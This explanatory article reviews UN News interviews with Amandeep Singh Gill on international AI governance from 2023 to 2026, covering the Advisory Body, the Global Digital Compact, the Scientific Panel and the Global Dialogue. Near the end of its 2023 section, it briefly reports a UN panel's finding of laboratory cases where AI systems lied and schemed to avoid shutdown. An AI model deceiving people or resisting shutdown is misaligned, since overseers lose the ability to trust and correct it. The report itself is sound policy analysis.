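# UN News interviews with Amandeep Singh Gill on AI governance, 2023 to 2026

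## Who Gill is, what UN News is, and which interviews exist

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian engineer and former diplomat who has been the United Nations' senior official for technology since 2022. UN News, the news service of the UN's own communications department, has interviewed him about artificial intelligence at intervals since May 2023. The UN had no body devoted to AI then. By July 2026, when UN News spoke to him in Geneva, governments had created a panel of scientists to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern it. Gill sat on the expert group that proposed both, and his office now helps to run the meeting. The interviews therefore record the UN's case for its own role in AI, as made by one of the people most involved.

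### Gill's career and titles

Gill earned a degree in electronics and electrical communications at Panjab University in Chandigarh and joined India's diplomatic service in 1992. According to the UN notice of his appointment, *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill of India*, he worked mostly on disarmament, strategic technologies and international security, had postings in Tehran and Colombo, and holds a doctorate from King's College London on "nuclear learning in multilateral forums". From 2016 to 2018 he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms control.

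Gill came to AI through his work on weapons. In 2017 he became chair of a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its members agreed on a set of guiding principles in August 2018, according to his World Economic Forum biography, *Amandeep Singh Gill*. The principles are not a treaty and put no legal duty on the states that agreed to them. Much of Gill's later work at the UN has also been for texts and forums that every government can accept, partly because they require little of any government.

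Gill next became executive director of the secretariat that supported the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had convened the panel to suggest how countries, companies and others could work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired it, though the UN's notice calls Gill the panel's "Co-Lead", which can give the impression that he was also a chair. The panel's report of June 2019, which Gill helped to deliver, was the first to outline a possible post of envoy on technology, the job he now holds.

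Gill spent the next three years in Geneva running I-DAIR, a research collaboration on AI and digital health. The UN created the envoy's post in 2021, and two people held it before him, for terms that were temporary or cut short. Guterres appointed Gill in June 2022, and he started work in New York on 18 July, according to Swissinfo's *‘If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy’*, for which he was interviewed that month.

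Until the end of 2024, Gill was the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, or Tech Envoy. On 1 January 2025 his office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and he became Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. His rank, Under-Secretary-General, stayed the same. He was still in post on 12 October 2026, when the Russian newspaper Kommersant published an interview with him titled *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* ("I don't think AI is capable of destroying humanity by itself"). But Guterres is stepping down after ten years as Secretary-General, and it is not yet known whether his successor will keep Gill. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the change of Secretary-General as coming at a critical moment for AI governance.

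### What his office can do and what only governments can do

Gill's office advises, convenes and coordinates. Guterres set out the envoy's role in the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* quotes at length. The envoy was to advise the UN's senior leadership on trends in technology and to be a "first port of call" for governments, companies and civil society that want to deal with the UN on digital matters. The office also coordinates the digital work of the UN's many agencies, but with "full respect" for their mandates, which means it cannot give them orders. The description gives Gill no authority over governments or companies.

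He seems to have been realistic about this when he took the job. He told Swissinfo that treaties are good but slow tools, and that the digital world needs a mix of binding treaties and non-binding recommendations. He hoped for an agreed set of principles followed by regular meetings at the UN, where governments and companies would feel the "soft pressure" of one another's scrutiny.

Anything firmer has to come from the UN's 193 member states, and Gill has usually been careful to say so. In late 2022 he described his hopes for a global agreement on digital technology in a question-and-answer piece, ITU News' *Establishing the Global Digital Compact*, which eTrade for all republished under the same title. He added that "its details and contours would be determined by UN member states". In June 2023, Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*, based on an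 interview with Gill, reported that the UN saw an urgent need for an international AI watchdog but that member states would have to align their policies first. According to a passage in Boston Global Forum's *UN Under-Secretary-General and Global Enlightenment Leader Amandeep Gill calls for AI watchdog* (2023), the UN could set up an advisory committee on its own because such a committee would not govern anyone.

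Four UN initiatives come up repeatedly in the interviews. The High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 experts whom Guterres brought together in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, including AI. Member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess evidence on AI but do not make policy. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created it in August 2025 and appointed its members on 12 February 2026. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting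 of governments, companies, scientists and civil society, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Most of these dates come from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *News and Resources*.

Guterres could set up the Advisory Body himself, since its members only gave advice. The other three needed the agreement of governments, and so did the conversion of Gill's office, which the General Assembly approved on 24 December 2024. None of this obliges a government to regulate AI in any particular way. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, and a binding rule would require a treaty that each state chose to join. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Global Dialogue as a discussion forum whose results are summaries by its co-chairs and contributions to other UN processes.

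### UN News as an in-house interviewer

UN News publishes articles, audio, podcasts and video about the work of the UN. Its journalists and Gill both work for the UN, under the same Secretary-General. Gill's May 2023 interview, *‘Getting our act together’ on AI, and ensuring nobody’s left behind*, appeared in UN News' *UN Interviews* series. In the weeks before, the series carried conversations with staff of the World Food Programme, UNICEF, the refugee agency and the UN Population Fund about their work in Sudan. It also had outside guests, such as the head of a fashion company, but in the typical interview a UN official explained to a UN journalist what the UN was doing.

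These interviews are good evidence of the UN's position on the day they were given, because Gill chooses his words for the record and UN News has no obvious motive to misquote him. They are much weaker evidence that the position is right, or that governments and companies share it. Gill has a stake in several of the subjects he discusses. The United Nations lists him as a member of the Advisory Body, whose recommendations led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. His office also shares the Global Dialogue's secretariat with two UN agencies and the Secretary-General's executive office. When he tells UN News that these bodies matter, he is judging his own work, and an interviewer from outside the UN would probably have pressed him on that.

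*UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* (Lennon, 2025), written for UN News, shows how the closeness can affect the prose. Conor Lennon called the two new bodies "landmark" in his own voice, and introduced one of Gill's quotations by writing that Gill "reinforced the groundbreaking step" the coming meeting represented. He quoted only Gill and Guterres, with no comment from a government that had doubts or from an outside researcher on what a discussion forum could achieve.

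Although UN News is the UN's own outlet, it sometimes publishes views that are uncomfortable for the UN and for governments. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), published the day before the Geneva meeting opened, carried interviews with four people, not including Gill. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His fellow co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, asked whether the UN's member states would act at all. Still, all four interviewees were co-chairs of the two UN bodies, so the range of people interviewed was narrow.

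UN News interviews differ from independent ones in format as well as ownership. In September 2023 the Associated Press, an independent news agency, interviewed Gill, and Fortune (2023) ran excerpts with the reporter's questions above his answers, so readers can judge whether he answered them. UN News has mostly published his words without the questions, which makes it hard to tell whether he volunteered a point or conceded it when pressed, and impossible to know which questions he left unanswered.

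### The interviews

Five UN News items between 2023 and 2026 feature Gill on AI, but not all are strictly interviews. The May 2023 conversation clearly is one. The July 2026 video, United Nations' *Geneva / AI Governance Interviews* (2026), is one in a more limited sense. The UN's television unit in Geneva produced it, and the accompanying text presents Gill as speaking to UN News. Lennon's article is a news story that includes remarks Gill made to UN News.

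The other two are doubtful cases. In UN News' *New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good*, a report from October 2023, Gill answers one question about disinformation from an unnamed questioner. Guterres launched the Advisory Body with remarks to the press, published as United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so the question may well have come from a reporter for another outlet. The 2024 podcast, UN News' *UN explores pathway to safe and inclusive AI*, draws on two panels from the General Assembly's high-level week that September. Gill spoke about "our shared digital future", and guests from LinkedIn, Roblox and UN Women talked about women working in technology. Mita Hosali, deputy director of the UN's News and Media Division, moderated both panels, so here too one UN official was questioning another.

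| Date | Format | Interviewer | Occasion | What can be read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, just before the 17th | Audio interview, UN News | Dominika Tomaszewska-Mortimer | World Telecommunication and Information Society Day | Summary only |
| 26 October 2023 | News report, UN News | Not named, perhaps not from UN News | Launch of the Advisory Body | Full report, with one question in paraphrase and quotations from the answer |
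| About late October 2024 | Podcast of recorded panels, UN News | Mita Hosali, as moderator | General Assembly high-level week, September 2024 | Summary only |
| September 2025 | News article by Lennon | Conor Lennon (byline) | Launch meeting of the Global Dialogue, New York, 25 September | Full article, with three quotations and no questions |
| 6 July 2026 | Video of 4 minutes 11 seconds with three speakers, United Nations | Not named | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Excerpts: two of Gill's answers word for word, no questions |

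There may well be other interviews, since UN News has services in other languages and its Arabic service, for one, has its own interviewers. The two items that exist in writing only as summaries give little beyond the topics. In May 2023, for instance, Gill talked about why it was not too late to regulate AI, but the summary does not include his reasons.

Other parts of the UN have also interviewed Gill. Two of these interviews come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, in autumn 2022. The first, from the agency's conference in Bucharest, appeared in ITU News as questions and answers. The second, the podcast *Digital Cooperation with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2022), followed on 21 November and has a machine-generated transcript with light corrections. Doreen Bogdan-Martin interviewed him on the podcast; by July 2026 she was head of the agency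 and appeared alongside Gill in the Geneva video.

The UN Chronicle, a UN magazine, spoke with Gill on 20 July 2023. Its one-sentence written summary lists the state of AI, its possible uses by the UN and the need for international governance. UN Web TV's *Global Cooperation on AI for the Benefit of Humanity* summarizes a 22-minute session he did in September 2025 at the SDG Media Zone, a studio that the UN sets up around the General Assembly. The moderator, the broadcaster Redi Tlhabi, came from outside the UN. UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI* (2026) reports on another interview, at the opening of the India AI Impact Summit on 16 February 2026. It paraphrases everything Gill said and does not name the interviewer.

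Journalists and researchers with no tie to the UN have also interviewed Gill, and their interviews are the best available check on the UN's own. The outlets include Swissinfo, Fox News, the Associated Press, Kommersant and TIME, which interviewed him in September 2024 for its profile *Amandeep Singh Gill*. In Carnegie Council's February 2023 podcast *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and his colleague Anja Kaspersen talked with him for an hour and a half, about twenty times the length of the Geneva video.

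## 2023: the case for UN action and the start of the Advisory Body

UN News released its interview with Gill on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared. Dominika Tomaszewska-Mortimer talked with him about using AI for good, why it was not too late to regulate, and why getting AI governance right would matter for multilateralism, the system in which states deal with common problems through bodies such as the UN. Only this summary of the audio is available in writing, and the same is true of the conversation he recorded on 20 July for the UN's magazine, UN Chronicle (2023).

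Gill discussed the same subjects at greater length that year in a February podcast, in interviews with Fox News and the Associated Press, and in an article he wrote in August with Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University. These sources cannot establish what he said in the two recordings, but they show how he was reasoning at the time.

### Why the UN, and why so soon

Gill's hopes for AI centred on the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and climate. At a September press event covered by Tech Brew (2023), he said the world had fallen behind at the halfway point and could not catch up without technology. His examples were small and practical, such as better information for doctors on drug-resistant microbes, and Farmer.CHAT, which uses generative AI to help small farmers in countries such as India, Kenya and Ethiopia. AI's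 effect on research impressed him most. He told Fox News that predicting the structure of proteins used to take years and now took months.

Gill's own article with Marwala gives reasons to doubt that AI can rescue the goals. According to United Nations University's *Secretary-General António Guterres Convenes Critical Body to Debate Global Governance* (2023), 2.7 billion people still had no internet connection. Developers also train medical diagnosis tools mainly on data from rich countries, which can make the tools dangerously inaccurate elsewhere. Gill and Marwala saw this as an argument for the UN, because if the benefits of AI depend so much on where people live, every country should have a say in how the world governs it.

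They argued for moving early by comparing AI with social media. They wrote that governments and experts should have discussed social media's effects globally at the outset, and that the world must not repeat the mistake with a technology that had reached 100 million users in two months. Gill was confident that governments could still act. When the Associated Press interviewed him on 22 September (Newsday, 2023) and asked whether governments could get their arms around AI, he answered "Definitely" (Peltz, 2023, *The UN’s tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*). But in June he had told Fox News that public institutions were "way behind" in understanding AI and coping with its effects. The two statements are compatible because governments can catch up, but he gave little evidence that they would.

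Wendell Wallach had already put the case against the UN to Gill in February, on Carnegie Council's podcast. Wallach said that some technology companies are more powerful than all but a few states, and that few governments understand what the companies make. Gill conceded that diplomats from foreign ministries lead UN negotiations and may not consult the ministries that know the subject. He also conceded that the UN needs more digital expertise and that its structure reflects the world of 1945. But he defended its slowness as necessary to include everyone, since small groups of like-minded states move faster but leave other countries behind.

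By September he was summing up the UN's advantages as inclusiveness, legitimacy and authority. He told Peltz that legitimacy comes from the UN's record of helping countries to manage biological, chemical, nuclear and space technology. To explain authority, he said that governments that have signed the UN's human rights treaties already have a duty to prevent AI features from shutting out a community or violating people's rights. A UN agreement on AI could build on such duties and create what he called "a kind of compliance pressure". However, the treaties bind only the states that have joined them, and they apply to companies mostly through those states' own laws.

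### The idea of a watchdog agency

In June 2023 Guterres called for an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Fox News interviewed Gill that month and reported an urgent need for a watchdog. In the quotations it published, Gill spoke of urgency in addressing the risks and the "governance gap" but did not call for an agency.

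He seems to have had practical doubts as well as legal ones. In February he had told Wallach and Anja Kaspersen that traditional arms control methods might not work for AI. An algorithm that helps doctors diagnose patients may keep learning after a regulator has approved it, and it is not clear when the regulator should check it again. Companies and armies also keep their data and algorithms confidential. Kaspersen, a former director of disarmament affairs at the UN in Geneva, added that states could agree only on what they knew they could verify. Gill preferred an approach where "you get what you can and then you build on top of that", starting with shared principles and regular meetings where governments compare experience, including their mishaps.

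The August article mentions the atomic energy agency again, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections. The three bodies differ greatly in power. Gill and Marwala suggested that a new UN entity could gather expertise for governments and support joint research, which is closest to the work of the climate panel. Governments later created something similar, the Scientific Panel, but they have not created an inspectorate.

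### The Advisory Body's members and mandate

A purely advisory group was much easier to set up, though it still took three years. Guterres had proposed one in 2020, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, and the UN called for nominations in the summer of 2023. The UN AI Advisory Body's draft presentation, *Governing AI for Humanity*, reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The UN had planned for up to 32 experts, but Guterres appointed 39 and announced them on 26 October.

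The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists ministers and officials from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Singapore and Kenya, along with academics, digital rights campaigners and a Franciscan friar. Gill was a member and also headed the office that housed the secretariat, according to the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

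The members served in their personal capacity and did not speak for their governments or employers. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres asked them for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on how to govern AI internationally, reach a shared understanding of its risks, and use it for the development goals. Final recommendations were due by the summer of 2024, in time for the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact.

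Some critics thought the UN was too remote from the technology industry for its efforts to matter. Soon after Gill's appointment in 2022, World Politics Review argued that UN officials and the heads of the big technology companies did not speak the same language. It gave as examples two phrases Gill had used in an interview, "human-centered digital transformation" and "digital cooperation". It also warned that the Compact could become another UN document that people ignored.

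The make-up of the Advisory Body partly addressed that complaint. Five members worked for technology companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face), and James Manyika of Google was co-chair with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation. But this led to the opposite complaint. Gizmodo's *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help* presented the launch as the UN asking technology companies how risky their own products were. Executives know what their companies are building, but they also have an interest in light rules. The five also didn't represent the whole industry, as nobody came from Meta, Amazon, Anthropic or a Chinese AI company.

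The Advisory Body's interim report gives mixed evidence on whether the executives softened its conclusions. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, noted that the report seemed to welcome self-regulation early on but later warned that AI governance in many countries could amount to companies policing themselves. He was also puzzled that a report so concerned with the concentration of power did not mention competition law. The omission may have been due to industry influence or haste.

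### Whether experts could narrow the gap

At the launch, Gill was asked how the experts could tackle misinformation and disinformation when global governance was not keeping pace with AI. According to UN News, he replied that the members had the latest knowledge of how technology affects societies, economies and politics, and that with it "we will be able to reduce this gap". They would also examine existing responses and where these fell short. He called this a first step and hoped that the Compact would make the work last so that governments would not be "caught napping".

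In his answer, Gill assumes that governance lags because governments lack knowledge. That is one cause of the delay, and an expert group can address it quickly. The Advisory Body first met by video on 27 October, then in New York on 7 and 8 December. It published its interim report on 21 December, eight weeks after the launch, which is faster than most UN negotiations move. The body could also give diplomats a text and options to start from when they negotiated the Compact.

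But governments also have to agree on what to do, pass laws and enforce them, and the Advisory Body could not speed that up. Governments were also acting outside the UN. Within a week of the launch, the United States issued an executive order on AI, and the countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit signed the Bletchley Declaration. Guterres told the summit that the UN was "now fully engaged" in the conversation about AI, according to Global Issues' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). Kaye wondered why governments and companies should care about the UN's role when so much was happening in national legislatures and boardrooms.

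The interim report proposed seven functions for international governance. United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) lists some of them, from regular assessments of AI to binding rules on accountability. As Kaye pointed out, the report did not say which functions the world should adopt. The watchdog idea was still included, as the last and most demanding of the seven.

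Disinformation, the subject of the original question, is a good test of Gill's answer. The experts quickly identified AI-made disinformation as a threat to elections, but their interim report did not yet tell governments how to deal with it. Kaye objected that identifying harms was not enough, and he urged the members to work out which rules of international law applied to electoral disinformation and which existing bodies could act on it. He was also surprised that the report never mentioned the UN's own human rights office, which had already done significant work on AI.

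When TIME asked Gill in late July 2024 about technology outpacing governance, he agreed that it was "one of the biggest challenges".

### The risks Gill named and left out

Gill named many risks in 2023, most of them harms that AI was already causing or could cause with the systems of the day.

| Risk | How Gill described it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and damage to democracy | Public institutions are unprepared for both | Fox News, Peltz |
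| Biased or incomplete data | Wrong decisions about prisoners and patients, and worse diagnoses in poorer countries | Fox News, United Nations University |
| Rushed deployment | What concerned him most in June | Fox News |
| Changes in the job market | Institutions are behind in coping with them | Fox News |
| Concentration of power | A few companies or people gain wealth and control of technology | Peltz, United Nations University |
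| False beliefs about AI | People delude themselves about what it can do | Peltz |
| Surveillance | Rich countries' tools undermine freedom in poorer ones | United Nations University |
| Use in finance and war | Failures could have effects around the world | United Nations University |

Gill does not mention human extinction in any of these sources or in the long Carnegie Council conversation. On the podcast, Wallach said that people cannot control autonomous weapons very well, and Gill cited Guterres's position that machines should not have the power to decide over life and death. Gill did not discuss whether people could lose control of AI more generally. Fox News and the Associated Press published only parts of what he told them, and he may have raised extinction or a general loss of control in the UN's two recordings. His article with Marwala is better evidence, because the two of them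 chose what to include. It lists the worries of AI's pessimists, from disinformation to autonomous weapons and monopolies, but does not mention extinction. The omission probably reflects Gill's own view, since he told Kommersant in 2026 that he did not think AI could destroy humanity by itself.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Guterres responded in June that "we must take those warnings seriously", as *Is the UN concerned about existential risk from AI?* records. His tone had changed by October, when he launched the Advisory Body "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios" and spoke instead about malicious use, inequality and lost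 trust in institutions.

Many researchers would have approved of the change. According to Silicon Republic's *UN launches international advisory body on AI governance* (2023), the computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan called the extinction statement "irresponsible scaremongering" because it distracted from real problems such as biased and unaccountable decisions. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from history that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not the technology itself. Gill's concern about power in a few hands is similar. Kaye praised the interim report for turning to current harms in a debate that had dwelt on "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools".

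On the other side, Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, saw no need to choose between the two concerns. They thought that catastrophic risks were real and that people should talk about present harms as well. Seventeen researchers, most of them at Oxford and including the philosopher Toby Ord, made a similar point when the Advisory Body asked for comments. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, they objected that the interim report alluded to existential risk only briefly, and in a way that could lead readers to doubt it. They asked for a precautionary approach, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective protection against damage that could be irreversible.

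The researchers had the better argument on this point. Gill had good reason to put documented harms first, especially since they fall heavily on countries with little say over AI. But Guterres had asked the Advisory Body for a shared understanding of the risks, and it could hardly produce one while giving so little space to a danger that the leaders of the main AI companies had publicly acknowledged. The view was represented on the body by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The UN has since moved towards this view. The Scientific Panel's 2026 report describes laboratory cases in which AI systems lied and schemed to avoid being shut down, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*.

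## 2024 and 2025: the Global Digital Compact, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In his TIME interview of late July 2024, two months before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, Gill still wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules to help the UN keep up with AI. He thought that the tools of arms control fell short for AI and that binding rules had become hard to negotiate. He also thought that governments should update their understanding of AI almost constantly, in what he called "software reboots", and that a new scientific panel could help by regularly assessing the technology.

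The UN also had to find ways to work with the companies that build AI. Gill said that company staff might leave a meeting knowing that something was wrong and fix it, even if they would not admit it there for fear that governments would "pick up the regulatory pen". That may well happen, but outsiders would have trouble checking. Gill also warned that the accountability gap grows if commitments are only voluntary.

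He valued such meetings partly because of the Cold War. In his view, the great powers missed a chance at talks in London in the mid-1950s to prevent an arms race, and they recognized the danger only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He hoped that even minimal cooperation on AI would create "some habits of working together" before an emergency.

### From seven recommendations to two new bodies

The UN AI Advisory Body considered an international watchdog agency for AI but did not recommend one in its final report, published in September 2024. Some of the organisations it consulted had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". But the Advisory Body reported that the overall feedback was that monitoring and enforcement would first need a treaty, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. Its members added that AI might one day need an institution with more authority. They mentioned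 extinction as a fear that some people had raised with them, but kept to near-term risks.

The Advisory Body made seven milder recommendations instead. Governments adopted the Compact only three days later, so they can hardly have drawn on the final report. During the months of negotiation, though, they had the body's interim report and briefings. The 26 June draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) already had an objective on governing AI "and emerging technologies", which the adopted text narrowed to AI alone.

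| Recommendation | In the Compact | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with a yearly report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | A commitment to create it | Survived, with one report a year and optional briefs |
| Policy dialogue twice a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents | A commitment to start it | Weakened: once a year, and no mention of incidents |
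| Standards exchange with a register of definitions and standards | An appeal to standards bodies to work together | Weakened |
| Network of centres offering training, computing power and data | A promise to use existing UN and other mechanisms | Weakened: a topic for the Global Dialogue |
| Global fund for AI | A request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | No fund |
| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Weakened |
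| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal, building on Gill's existing office | Survived as an office for all digital technology |

The cheaper proposals fared best, and developing countries got a place in the new bodies but little new money. Gill had told TIME that these countries needed two things above all, a part in governance and help with capacity building. The Advisory Body estimated that poorer countries needed $350 million to $1 billion a year, partly in donated services, to get basic access to AI skills, data and computing power. It noted that none of the 100 largest computing clusters capable of training big models was in a developing country. Guterres was still appealing for a fund in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

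The October 2024 UN News podcast included Gill's conversation with Mita Hosali. According to its written summary, AI could help the world reach the Sustainable Development Goals but needs safeguards to make it useful, safe and inclusive. The recording was probably the 14-minute session that UN Web TV lists as *Towards a Common Digital Future*, since the speaker, moderator and occasion match. According to the UN Web TV summary, the Compact came from a process led by Sweden and Zambia, with more than 5,000 participants. Neither summary gives Gill's opinion of what governments had left out.

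### How the Scientific Panel works

Governments took another 11 months to agree on how the two bodies would operate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August as resolution 79/325, sets out the rules.

The Secretary-General publishes criteria for the Scientific Panel's 40 members and invites applications, giving "due consideration" to government nominees. He then recommends a list to the General Assembly, which appoints the members for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, which stops the United States and China from dominating the Panel but may exclude some of the best researchers. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their declarations up to date. UN employees cannot join, so Gill could not move from the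 Advisory Body to the Panel. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Panel analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but has no right to see companies' unpublished data. Its yearly summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For instance, the Panel could tell governments how often a kind of AI system fails or what a law in one country has achieved, but it could not tell them to pass that law.

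It also has to leave out military AI, a limit that grew stricter during the negotiations. The second revision of the text used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. The third revision applied them to the resolution, and by 17 July the fourth had extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The Assembly kept that wording. As a result, neither body can take up autonomous weapons, on which Gill had chaired talks in Geneva. The limit may be hard to apply in practice, because armies and civilians can use the same models.

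The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not require governments to approve the report first, whereas governments go through the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line before publication. The AI panel should therefore be able to work faster and write more bluntly, but governments may find it easier to ignore a report they never approved.

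### How the Global Dialogue works, and why neither body can bind anyone

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and takes place alongside an existing UN meeting, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Ministers and other senior officials speak, the Panel presents its findings, and governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss set themes, including safe AI, human rights, open-source models and the lack of computing power in developing countries. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary that governments do not negotiate or sign.

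In 2027 the co-chairs will hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These would only feed into a review of the Compact, which is not binding either. The General Assembly may use the same review to decide whether the two bodies continue.

Neither body has inspectors, a complaints procedure or the power to punish, and governments and companies do not have to report to either. The Advisory Body hoped that the Panel would inform the Dialogue much as the climate panel informs the UN's climate conferences. But governments at those conferences negotiate under a treaty they have joined, and the UN has no such treaty on AI.

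Reporters had anticipated this problem at a press conference recorded in UN Geneva's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). An Associated Press journalist asked how the UN could stop countries from treating its standards as a mere guidebook. Carme Artigas, the Advisory Body's co-chair, spoke of the UN's record and its ability to coordinate, which did not really answer the question. When Emma Farge of Reuters asked whether the proposals would be binding, Artigas said people could "decide to adopt or not".

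In his UN News article of September 2025, Lennon wrote that one purpose of the Dialogue was to "share significant AI incidents". This purpose comes from the Advisory Body's recommendation. Governments did not include it in the resolution, which mentions only best practices and lessons learned. A government can still describe an accident, but nobody is responsible for collecting such reports. The omission was a loss, since Gill had argued in 2023 for meetings where governments compare their mishaps.

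### Gill's remarks of September 2025

Gill told UN News that the Panel and the Dialogue were "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance" and a promise to future generations to keep humanity at the centre of technological progress. "Building blocks" is a fair description, because he had argued since 2022 for starting with principles and regular meetings and adding to them later, and the UN now had both. Outside the UN, the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* called the resolution a "timely and substantive step". But "architecture" suggests an overall plan, and governments had not agreed on one.

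He discussed the two bodies again that month in his SDG Media Zone session. The one-sentence summary on UN Web TV and the United Nations transcript site quotes Guterres calling them a "pathbreaking milestone" but does not quote Gill.

Gill also told UN News that the Panel would "narrow the cone of uncertainty" around AI's risks, opportunities and impacts. The phrase comes from hurricane forecasting, where a cone on the map shows the probable path of a storm's centre. The cone widens for later days because forecasts are less certain further ahead, and better data and models make it narrower.

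The dispute over open AI models, which the Advisory Body suggested as a subject for the Panel, shows how this could work for AI. The developer of an open model publishes it for anyone to download and change. Critics fear that someone could remove the safeguards and use the model to help make a biological weapon. Defenders reply that much of the information is available anyway, and that open models free poorer countries from depending on a few foreign companies. A government that knows little about the evidence could reasonably expect anything from no added danger to a catastrophe.

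The Panel could gather experiments that compare what beginners achieve with and without a model's help, and tests of how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. If it found that models help beginners a lot with planning but much less with laboratory work, governments could drop the most extreme views on both sides and look for protection at the laboratory stage. They would still have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of open models, because the Panel's report must not prescribe policy.

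The cone may not narrow as neatly as Gill implied. Companies hold much of the best evidence on their own models and can withhold it. New research can also show that a question is more open than people thought. An annual report is less frequent than the almost constant updates Gill asked for in 2024, and by the time the Panel has assessed the studies of one generation of models, companies may have released the next. The optional briefs could help if the members, who have other jobs, find time to write them.

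### Whether 118 countries were left out

Lennon supported the case for the new bodies with two figures from the Advisory Body's final report. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, and only seven belonged to all of them.

The Advisory Body had picked seven initiatives from outside the UN that included countries from more than one region. They were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a G7 ministerial statement, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant document. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

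The finding that only seven countries belonged to all the initiatives is close to meaningless, because the Advisory Body's list included a G7 statement and the G7 has only seven member countries. China and India could not have qualified, whatever else they signed. Lennon added that all seven were from the developed world, which also follows from including the G7 statement.

The figure of 118 is much better evidence. A country needed to endorse only one of the seven documents to be left out of the count, yet about three in five endorsed none, most of them in the Global South. But some of these initiatives are open to countries beyond their founders, so a government may have been absent because it never tried to join. Counting the African Union's members as participants through the Union would also probably have cut the total by dozens. The Advisory Body's choice not to count them is defensible,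 though, because a government represented only through a regional bloc has less say than one that takes part directly.

The UN has been careless in repeating the numbers. The Advisory Body stated that its count excluded UN initiatives, but the press release, United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), and Lennon's article both omit this. Readers of either could easily and wrongly conclude that 118 countries had taken no part in any major international agreement on AI. The count was also a year old when UN News used it, and the Advisory Body had warned that its analysis would probably be out of date within months.

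### Whether it was "the first time"

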